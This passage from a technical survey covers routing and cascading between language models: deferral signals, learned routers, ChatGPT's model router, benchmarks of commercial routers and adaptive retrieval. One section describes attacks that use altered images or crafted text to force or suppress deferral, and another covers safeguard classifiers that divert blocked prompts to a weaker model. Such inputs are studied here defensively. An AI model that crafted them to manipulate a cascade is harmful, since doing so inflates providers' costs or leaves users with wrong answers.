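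That condition fails when some questions are too hard for both models. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that both models usually get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so a second call helps mostly on questions of middling difficulty. Ranking by difficulty puts the questions neither model can answer first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the number of steps in the reference solution had an AUROC of only 0.52 for predicting which questions the large model would get right after the small one had failed. On PopQA, which has many obscure facts, they found that neither model had the knowledge to answer, so deferring was the wrong remedy.

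Jitkrittum and colleagues name three other situations in which the weak model's confidence misleads, and tested each with image classifiers:

- **A specialist strong model.** The second model may be excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest. They trained one on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the others. A threshold on the first model's confidence then sent it many photographs of other things, which it labelled badly.
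- **Noisy labels.** If some classes carry random labels, both models do no better than chance on them. The first model is unsure, so the cascade pays for a second answer that is no better.
- **Shifted data.** They trained both models with few examples of some classes and tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the smaller model's confidence did not reveal.

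Taking the second model's confidence into account helped little when that model was a generalist with ordinary training data. This explains why simple thresholds often work well, at least for images.

### Predicting how much a second call would help

A cascade can't use the strong model's confidence to decide whether to defer, because getting that confidence requires calling the strong model. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the gain from deferring, using the first model's outputs. Each training example is labeled 1 if only the strong model was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. At run time, the system defers when the predicted value exceeds c.

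This beat the plain threshold in all three problem cases. But if the strong model's errors follow no pattern that the network can detect, the network can do no better than predict the same average value for every question, and the rule falls back to ordinary confidence. The rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other photographs, its errors became less predictable, and a learned rule that did well on its training data did badly on the test data.

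Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, based deferral partly on an estimate of how accurately the large model would answer, made without running it on the new question. They ran Llama 2 70B once on a set of training questions, sorted its answers into ten groups by uncertainty, and measured the accuracy of each group. They then trained a tiny language model to predict that accuracy from the question alone. A classifier combined this estimate with signals from the layers of the smaller Llama 2 13B to predict whether the larger model would correct the smaller one's mistake. This cut deferrals by up to 42.5% on multiple-choice questions compared with standard cascades. Some of the improvement came from the 13B model's layer signals, which also helped without the estimate.

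Predicting the gain from deferring remains harder than predicting failure. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tested this on systems that choose between cheaper and more expensive ways for models to work together on a problem. Language models that made this choice without special training solved more problems than simpler selectors did, but mainly because they chose the more expensive options too often.

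### Scoring an answer made of many tokens

The sum of an answer's token log-probabilities falls as the answer gets longer, and the average can hide a token the model was unsure of. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) found that both problems distort decisions about when to defer. In translations from French, using the sum led to deferring long outputs too often, and using the average did the same for short ones. Length was somewhat useful for deciding when to defer, because the longest translations often repeated themselves, but the sum gave it too much weight.

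They also tried quantiles of the token probabilities. The 0 quantile is the probability of the least likely token, and about 80% of the token probabilities fall below the 0.8 quantile. They then trained a small network on many quantiles plus the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong.

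The table shows the change in the area under the deferral curve relative to random deferral, for two models from Google's FLAN-T5 family.

| Task | Sum | Average | Least likely token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Trivia | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
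| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

A developer who picked one of the simple scores without testing it could easily do worse than deferring at random. The learned rule was the most consistent, although the plain sum beat it on Swahili. The percentage differences on trivia look dramatic partly because the cascade got fewer than one question in ten right at best, so small absolute differences become large relative ones. These models are also far weaker than today's, for which the best score may differ.

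Giving the learned rule a signal from the large model's first layer raised the trivia figure to 19.6%. Getting this signal takes less computation than a full call to the large model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API rarely provide.

### The price of sampling first

Pishehvar and colleagues used a version of semantic entropy to decide when a small model should defer GSM8K questions to a model about twelve times its size. The measure predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, and the cascade was up to nine percentage points more accurate than one that deferred the same number of questions at random.

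But the cascade has to draw all its samples before it can decide anything, and it pays for them on every question. If it draws k samples, defers a share r of the questions, and a large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model one, the cascade is cheaper than always calling the large model only when

k + rγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − r)

A cascade that draws ten samples from the small model and defers 30% of questions saves money only if the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as the small one. If cost is proportional to size, a cascade whose large model is twelve times the size of the small one must defer fewer than 17% of questions to save money. The comparison with random deferral doesn't show this, because it includes the cost of the samples for both policies. Agreement between samples is a good signal but an expensive one to use in a cascade, so a probe or a token-based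 score will often be a better choice even if it ranks answers slightly worse.

Some of what sampling detects may also be visible in the question. On a set of invented arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that a rule based on the number of digits and operations did almost exactly as well as semantic entropy, without running any model. On GSM8K, however, entropy was much better than the solution's step count at predicting the small model's errors.

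### Retraining the small model to know when to defer

All these rules take the small model as it is. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, retrain it so that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their method, Gatekeeper, starts from a model that has already learned its task and trains it further with the loss

L = α · L_right + (1 − α) · L_wrong

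L_right covers the predictions that the model currently gets right and rewards higher confidence in them. L_wrong covers those it gets wrong and pushes the model's probabilities towards equal values for every option. For a language model, both terms apply token by token. α, between 0 and 1, controls the balance between them. Training never shows the model the correct answer to a question it gets wrong, so a low α mostly teaches it to be unsure.

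Rabanser and colleagues measured success as the share of the possible improvement over random deferral that the cascade achieved. A score of 0 means deferral was no better than random, and 1 means the small model deferred all its wrong answers before any of its right ones. They used Google's Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the large one. On the easy and challenging parts of ARC, the school science questions, Gatekeeper improved the score by factors of 7 and 10, respectively, over the same model without the extra training. The score can't exceed 1, so the untrained model must have scored about 0.1 or less on the challenging part, which is an easy baseline to beat. Prompting the model to be less confident, or to answer "N", when unsure did not reliably help.

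Improving deferral reduced the small model's own accuracy. Low values of α gave the best deferral but the largest losses in accuracy, as the model began to miss some questions it used to answer correctly. High values preserved accuracy but improved deferral little. The same pattern appeared in image classifiers and in PaliGemma, a family of models that answer questions about pictures. After training, the small model's confidence also tracked the quality of its captions more closely.

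The deferral score only partly reflects this loss of accuracy. It compares each small model's deferral with ideal deferral for that model's own answers, so it can rise even as the cascade gets fewer questions right. At a deferral rate of 10%, for example, the small model still gives 90% of the answers, and a drop in its accuracy could outweigh the gain from better deferral. Comparing the accuracy of whole cascades at the same deferral rate is a better way to choose α.

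### What a cascade can gain over its fallback

A cascade usually aims to cost less than its strongest model, but it can also be more accurate, as in the ten-question example. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give a simple identity for when this happens. On the deferred questions, the cascade and its fallback give the same answers. Any difference between them must come from the questions that the first model keeps:

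accuracy of cascade − accuracy of fallback = s · (a₁ − a₂)

Here s is the share of questions kept, and a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first model and the fallback on those questions. The fallback's advantage on the deferred questions, however large, cannot make the cascade more accurate than the fallback alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch studied AI judges, which grade writing against a list of criteria. Their first model was usually Jev, a fast classifier from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. One example uses 352 verdicts on the quality of chatbot replies. Human ratings were the standard, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the fallback model. The counts of correct verdicts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

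| | 301 kept | 51 deferred | All 352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 164 | 7 | 171 (48.6%) |
| Gemini | 169 | 22 | 191 (54.3%) |
| Cascade | 164 | 22 | 186 (52.8%) |

Jev's confidence worked well here for choosing which verdicts to defer. Jev was nearly always wrong on those verdicts, and Gemini got three times as many of them right. But Gemini was also slightly better on the verdicts that Jev kept, so the cascade scored lower than Gemini alone. A stricter threshold raised the cascade's score to 54.8%, barely above Gemini's.

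Deferring can bring a large gain only if the two models make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether three language models repeated Jev's most confident errors on seven sets of ratings. The models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Across all nine sets in the study, no cascade from Jev to a cheaper-tier language model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

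The argument for these cascades is therefore that they cost less. On most of the nine sets, a cascade tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much. When the threshold was chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy was usually within about two points of that model's. Similar errors even help here, because keeping a confident wrong verdict loses no accuracy if the expensive judge would have given the same one.

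Pishehvar and colleagues use the same reasoning to propose a check that developers can run before building a cascade. Even a perfect selector can beat the large model only on questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. Developers can count these questions in a few hundred labeled examples. If there are almost none, the cascade can save money but can't improve accuracy much.

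### Passing on non-answers

When a model abstains, a cascade can use the abstention as its signal to defer, without needing a separate one. Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, tested this in November 2026 on 144 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 went first, and under the simple rule, every question it left unanswered went to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

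They compared it with a learned rule that estimated how much each of three other models would improve on Haiku's answer and subtracted a penalty for the extra cost. The rule used the question and 16 features of Haiku's response, such as its length and any expressions of doubt. They fitted the rule on 120 earlier questions and tuned it on 60 more, with a budget of $0.678 per 1,000 questions.

| Policy | Right out of 144 | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
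|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 alone | 85 | 59.0% | $0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone | 86 | 59.7% | $0.83 |
| Learned deferral | 87 | 60.4% | $0.65 |
| Every non-answer passed on | 92 | 63.9% | $0.71 |
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | 99 | 68.8% | $7.86 |

Haiku left 16 questions unanswered, and GPT got seven of them right. The learned rule sent GPT only four of the 16 and recovered two right answers. It stayed within the budget, which the simple rule exceeded by about 5%. Sending GPT unanswered questions at random until the cost matched the learned rule's would have given 86.1 right answers on average, so the extra features added less than one right answer. The ranking stayed the same when Tariq and Guinan dropped three questions that resembled earlier ones and weighted the three subject areas equally. Haiku then scored 58.56%, learned deferral 59.95% and the simple rule 63.47%.

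The simple rule got six more questions right than GPT alone, at a lower price. By the identity, this advantage must come from the 128 questions that Haiku answered, of which Haiku got 85 right and GPT 79. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Haiku did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and GPT did better on questions about the research literature. The rule's advantage may not hold in other rounds, since in an earlier round of 120 questions it got 80 right and GPT alone got 82.

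A rule that calls a second model only after a non-answer can't catch wrong answers. Haiku answered 43 of the 144 questions incorrectly, and none of those errors triggered a second call. Four of the 16 non-answers were refusals rather than abstentions. An owner may not want to pass refusals to a second model, since it might answer a request that the first declined on policy grounds.

### Cascades in products, and inputs that distort them

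Companies have begun to offer cascades as ready-made software. Cascadeflow, an open-source tool from Lemony.ai, runs a low-cost model, evaluates its output and calls a stronger model if the quality is too low. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, cite a reported cost reduction of up to 85%, but the saving for a particular product depends on how many of its questions the cheap model can handle. In this design, the surrounding software decides when to call the stronger model. A small model that made this decision itself, partway through a task, would need to detect when it was likely to fail, and the tests by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues suggest that it would call the larger one too rarely.

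Any system that spends money according to a model's confidence gives users a reason to manipulate that confidence. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *FORCED DEFERRAL* that specially altered images can make a weak model unsure of nearly all its answers. They tested cascades built from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models on three sets of questions about images. The cascades sent nearly all the altered inputs to the strong model, even with thresholds that normally defer only a small share. On one set, the small Gemma model's average probability for its chosen option fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

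The person who sends such an image is more likely to get a correct answer, while the provider pays for the stronger model. With a threshold meant to defer 10% of questions, the attack raised the Gemma cascade's accuracy on MMBench, a set of general questions about images, from 74% to 90%, about as high as the strong model's. A provider might therefore detect the attack by monitoring the deferral rate, but not by monitoring the quality of answers. The attack requires access to the weak model or a closely related one, so cascades that start with an open model are more vulnerable.

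An attacker can craft text that makes a cascade call the stronger model needlessly, or that stops it from deferring and leaves the user with the weak model's wrong answer. Sun and colleagues tested such attacks against 33 cascades on nine question sets. In the worst cases, the attacks cut accuracy by 84.6%, raised token use by 148.9% and increased running time by 108.9%. Each attack aimed at one kind of damage, so no single input caused all three.

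Simple defences have done little so far. Liu and colleagues tried compressing the images, adding random noise and reducing the number of colours before passing them to the weak model. Compression weakened the attack most, but none of these methods restored normal deferral. A provider can still limit its bill by capping how many strong-model calls each user can trigger, but a cap doesn't help when an attacker stops the cascade from deferring.

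## Choosing the model before any answer is written

A cascade must generate the weak model's answer before it can decide whether to defer. A *router* picks the model from the question alone, so the owner pays for only one answer and the user doesn't wait for a second. But the router must predict how well each model would do without seeing any of their answers.

### Predicted accuracy minus the price of cost

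For each model i and question x, a typical router makes two estimates. One is q_i(x), the chance that the model would answer correctly, and the other is c_i(x), the cost of its answer. The router then picks the model with the highest value of

q_i(x) − λ · c_i(x)

Here λ is how much accuracy the owner will give up to save one unit of cost. It is not the λ in Chow's rule. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and at a very high λ it always picks the cheapest model.

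Cost is fairly easy to estimate from the question's length, the model's average answer length and the price per token. To estimate accuracy, a developer usually runs every model on thousands of training questions and grades the answers. A small classifier can learn from these grades, or the router can find the training questions most similar to the new one and check which models got them right.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) proved in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* that this rule gives the highest expected accuracy for a fixed average budget, if the estimates are right. Total accuracy and total cost are both sums over questions, so picking the option with the highest value for each question gives the highest total value. The owner raises λ until average spending meets the budget. Any policy that spent the same and got more answers right would have a higher total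 value, which is impossible.

Their example has two models that cost 0.9 and 1 per question, with λ = 1:

| Type of question | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | A |
| Code | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | B |
| General | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | Tie |

Sending every tied question to B might exceed the budget, while sending them all to A might leave money unspent. The best policy therefore splits them at random, for example 70% to A and 30% to B.

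### Combining a router with a cascade

Seeing an answer first is worth paying for only if it says much more about the model's chance of being right than the question did. Dekoninck and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method they call *cascade routing*, which can start with any model and skip any other. It works in steps:

1. List every set of models that includes those already run. Estimate each set's quality as the expected quality of its best answer, and its cost as the sum of its models' costs.
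2. Pick the set with the highest quality minus λ times cost. If it contains no new models, stop and return the best answer so far.
3. Otherwise run the cheapest new model in the set, update the estimates in light of its answer, and repeat.

Suppose a weak model costs 0.5 and has an estimated quality of 0.5, while a strong one costs 1 and has an estimated quality of 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the weak model scores 0.45 and the strong one 0.70, so the system runs the strong model first. If the estimated quality of the strong model's answer then drops to 0.1, stopping scores 0 and trying the weak model as well scores 0.35. The system therefore tries the weak model, which an ordinary cascade could not do after running the strong one. With λ = 1, the system would start with the weak model.

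Dekoninck and colleagues compared the methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against cost, given as a percentage. The random split in the table assigns questions at random among the most cost-efficient models, regardless of what the questions are.

| Test | Random split | Router | Threshold cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, ten models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
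| Maths and programming, Qwen models | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma models | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 |

The large gains came from unusually good information. For software repairs, the system could run the benchmark's own tests on each proposed repair to check whether it worked. For maths and programming, the estimates used the name of the benchmark each question came from, and the pool included models specialised in each subject. In the multiple-choice tests, the estimates relied on token probabilities, and cascade routing beat the plain router by well under one point.

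### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience with GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when users switched models manually. Preferences and switches show which responses users like, and those are not always correct.

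Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the router as a replacement for a model menu he called a "very confusing mess". But *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that users missed their favourite older models and resented losing control over which model they used. Some suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models, according to the news site The Decoder. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying users.

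OpenAI also used routing for safety. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 3 October, OpenAI had improved the fast model so that it handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending messages showing such signs to the fast model, which answered sooner.

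Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its Free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models. According to a brief news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), OpenAI did so because daily use of ChatGPT had suffered. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but people preferred fast answers to better ones. The routing formula counts waiting time against a model, and a router that underestimates it will choose the slow model too often.

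In March 2026, OpenAI turned the automatic mode into a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" for paying users, according to a copy of its notice in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). When GPT-6 arrived in ordinary chats in October 2026, OpenAI assigned models mainly by subscription. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning levels from "Instant" to "Extra High".

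### Answers from a weaker model after a safeguard block

A system can also send a question to a weaker model because the strong one isn't allowed to answer it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked this way, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Classifiers checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and blocked flagged prompts before they reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback that retried the prompt on Opus 4.8.

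These blocks were refusals, not abstentions, and evaluators had to decide whether to count the substitute model's answers. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published one set of scores with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and another that counted refusals as failures. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8's help, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 therefore made up about 38 points of the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other kinds of task, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

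Some evaluators could also miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the fallback's effect on the pass rate.

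### Why routers stall

An ideal router, usually called an *oracle*, would choose a model that answers correctly whenever the pool contains one. Existing routers fall far short of this, and years of new designs have barely narrowed the gap.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected over 400,000 records of 33 models answering questions from 21 question sets. It tested ten routing methods, some on 20 small models and some on 13 leading ones from 2025. On the small models, the best methods nearly tied with one another and did about as well as a rule that gives each question set to the model that is best on it overall. This suggests that the routers mostly recognised the subject of a question. Replacing the component that turns questions into numbers with a much weaker one made little difference.

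Routers did worst on questions that few models could answer. On 11.9% of the test questions, at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, and two leading routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, picked a successful model less than a quarter of the time.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, while even the best router setups were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. One of the simplest methods, looking up similar training questions, was on average within 0.1 points of the best method.

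Lu and colleagues think routers fall short of the oracle because they learn which models are good overall but can't tell which one will solve a particular hard question. They counted a question as hard if at most about 30% of the models got it right. On hard questions, the routers chose models in nearly the same proportions as on all questions, favouring the strongest, although the models that answered correctly were spread across the pool. Hard questions were a minority in every benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Two good routers could choose different models for up to 70% of questions and still have almost the same accuracy, because switching from one router to the other gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

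Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 questions to over 300,000, used a larger language model to read the questions, and fine-tuned that model for routing. Together, these changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average and left the routers 13.3 points below the oracle. The lookup method matched their average with the same data and larger model, but without fine-tuning.

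Luck can inflate an oracle's score, since a large pool will often contain a model that happened to guess right. To test for this, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and used the majority result. About 93% of the gap remained, so random variation between attempts explains little of it. But a model may also pick the right option every time for a bad reason, which repeated sampling can't detect and no router could be expected to predict from the question.

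### Six commercial routers and a random split

In October 2026, Wang, White and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings (*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, 2026). They used 800 questions split equally among eight categories, including coding, maths, office work and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. For each question, they recorded which model the router chose, then ran that model themselves so that all costs and answers came from the same procedure.

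The baseline randomly split questions between two models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5. Sending a share p of questions to Opus gives an expected accuracy and cost on the straight line between the two models, so p can be set to match the cost of any router. Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less, so the line is high and almost flat. At $10 per 1,000 questions, the split got 81.2% right, and at $40 it got 81.5%.

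The table gives results for nine of the 14 settings. Its last column uses an older pair of models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, because some routers didn't yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Points above or below the Flash–Opus split | Points above or below the Luna–Sol split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto-beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 | −6.1 |
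| OpenRouter auto-beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 | −5.1 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 | −6.0 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 | −8.0 |

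No router setting beat the Flash–Opus split. Only the vLLM router, which Wang and colleagues had fitted on their own training questions, came within the margin of error. When they compared each router with a random split between two models it could have used, five settings tied and the other nine did worse.

Some of these comparisons are not quite fair. OpenRouter picks the models its users choose most often for a type of task and doesn't predict quality. Nadir's customers choose their own models from a short list, but Wang and colleagues chose them for the test. All the questions were in English and from benchmarks, with one answer per model.

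Wang and colleagues trace the poor results to four patterns.

*Difficulty blindness* means that a router's choice of model has little to do with how hard the question is. One study measured difficulty as the share of 26 models that got the question wrong, and correlated it with the strength of the chosen model. On a scale from −1 to 1, no router's correlation was above 0.20.

*Length reversal* occurs when a router sends questions with long answers to cheaper models. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder (correlation 0.52), so a router that responded to difficulty would send them to more expensive models. Five of the 14 settings showed a clear reversal.

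*Semantic matching* means choosing a model by the question's subject. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model, whether they were easy or hard.

*Roster suboptimality* means having the wrong models to choose from. Orca used 96 different models on the test, and most of the routers used many models that were neither the cheapest nor the most accurate for their price. Wang and colleagues calculated what a router could achieve if it knew each question's true difficulty and sent harder questions to stronger models. With the best pair of models, such a router was never more than one point below the best roster of any size. They also looked for models with special strengths, but the strengths they found were weak.

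### Why the hardest questions stay with the cheap model

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual scoring encourages the first three patterns. It rewards a router for getting the most right answers at a given cost, and the router can gain few right answers on the hardest questions.

They show this with two curves, one for each model's chance of success as questions get harder. In the *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing, a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty d with probability σ(θ − d), where σ is the same function as in the hidden-state probes. The gain from using the strong model is the vertical distance between the curves:

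σ(θ_strong − d) − σ(θ_weak − d)

For abilities of 2 and 0, the numbers are:

| Difficulty | Strong model | Weak model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The two-model deferral rule compares the gain with the cost. The gain is largest halfway between the two models' abilities and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

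The same thing happened with real models. Wang and colleagues paired Opus 5 with a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, and sent one fifth of the questions to Opus. Accuracy was 6.3 points lower when Opus got the hardest fifth than when it got the next hardest fifth. Answer length distorted the choice even more. Sending Opus the fifth with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy, 1.6 points below the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking", because the router uses the strong model where its answers are cheapest.

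A proposed alternative method for scoring routers counts how often a router sends hard questions to the strong model, whether or not the answers are right, and measures accuracy and cost only on the easier questions. It charges every answer at the model's average price, which removes the incentive to favour short answers. It also tests whether the router can rank questions from a single source by difficulty.

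Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a router for using the strong model on questions no model can solve is a value judgement. They argue that users would prefer the better model's attempt. This makes sense if a partly right answer is useful. But if answers are either right or wrong, an owner gains nothing by paying more for a wrong one, and abstaining would be better than using either model. Charging average prices is easier to justify when comparing how well routers estimate difficulty, though an owner still has to pay the actual bill.

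Wang and colleagues, who work at the company Fastino Labs, built their own router to show that the four patterns are avoidable. It estimates each question's difficulty from the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and sends questions above a threshold to Opus 5 and the rest to Flash. It avoided all four patterns but didn't beat the random split either, and it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower on question types missing from its training data. Flash and Opus performed so similarly that there was little to gain by choosing between them. When gpt-oss-20b replaced Flash, even routing with perfect knowledge of difficulty scored 6.4 points below the random split at $40 per 1,000 questions, because the hardest questions also had the longest and most expensive answers.

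### How the baseline changes the verdict

Routers look much better when the alternative is sending every question to the strongest model. In LLMRouterBench, the best routing methods matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model in the pool, at up to 31.7% lower cost, or beat its accuracy by up to 4%. These figures use each method's best setting, and several methods never matched GPT-5. OpenRouter's accuracy was 24.7% lower, although it chose from a different set of models. A good router can save money for a company that sends every question to an expensive model. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the company should first check whether a cheaper model, such as Flash in their test, would do almost as well.

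Routers also have room to improve, since they still fall short of the oracle. In Dekoninck and colleagues' simulations with eleven models, a plain router beat the random split by 12.8 points when its estimates were close to the truth and by 2.0 points when they were very noisy. Lu and colleagues suggest letting the router see the start of a model's answer, which would make it partly a cascade.

"The best single model" can mean the model that did best on the test questions or the one that did best on separate training questions. Only the second can be chosen in advance. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured the difference between the two for safety routers, which send each request to the model least likely to produce something harmful. They used 393 requests in seven categories and tested the router on categories it had not been trained on. The table gives the share of requests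 that led to harmful output.

| Models in the pool | Best model, picked on the test | Best model, picked in training | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router does worse in every row than the single model chosen using the test results, but better than the one chosen using the training data. With 44 models, at least one always happened to produce no harmful output on the category being tested, but nobody could have known beforehand which one. The router's apparent advantage over the model chosen using the training data is modest. In 82% to 91% of the pools with up to five models, it sent every request to that same model, and the median difference was zero.

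The bias was much smaller, at 0.3 to 3.0 points, when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. In that case, the router beat even the model picked using the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina also found that picking the best model in hindsight made no difference in LLMRouterBench's own setting with its full pool of models.

The random split in the commercial study may have a similar advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose Flash and Opus after seeing how the 26 models performed. A bias of a point or two could explain the smallest deficits in their table, but not those of eight to ten points. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the single model or the pair on one set of questions, then comparing it with the router on another set at the same cost.

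## Retrieving evidence before answering

A router can only choose among existing models, and sometimes none of them has learned the fact needed to answer a question. A search can supply that fact. Searching before answering is usually called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

As with deferral, searching is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the increase in error rate we would accept to avoid a search. But a search can lower that chance, because a model that would have answered correctly may switch to a wrong answer after reading a retrieved passage.

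### How often a search helps and how often it hurts

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six sets, with and without passages from Wikipedia. In the table below, questions in the first three sets mostly ask for a single fact, and those in the other three require combining several. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used the same set-up and reported the accuracy of an ideal chooser, which searches only when the model's own answer would be wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

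| Question set | Never search | Always search | Ideal chooser | Right only with search | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 16.2% | 11.2% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 12.6% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
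| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 16.4% | 5.8% | 6.4% |

On TriviaQA and MuSiQue, searching made more answers wrong than it corrected. The headroom, which is the gap between the ideal chooser and the better fixed policy, ranges from 4.8 to 12.6 points. Some of this gap is due to chance, since a model can give two different answers to the same question even without any passages.

### Ways to decide

A system can decide whether to search before the model writes anything. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) trains a small language model to sort questions by complexity into those that need no search, one search or several. The training labels are assigned automatically, based on which strategies answered each question correctly and what kind of dataset the question came from. For the most complex questions, the system uses IRCoT, a method in which the model writes a sentence of reasoning, searches with that sentence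 as the query, and repeats until it reaches an answer.

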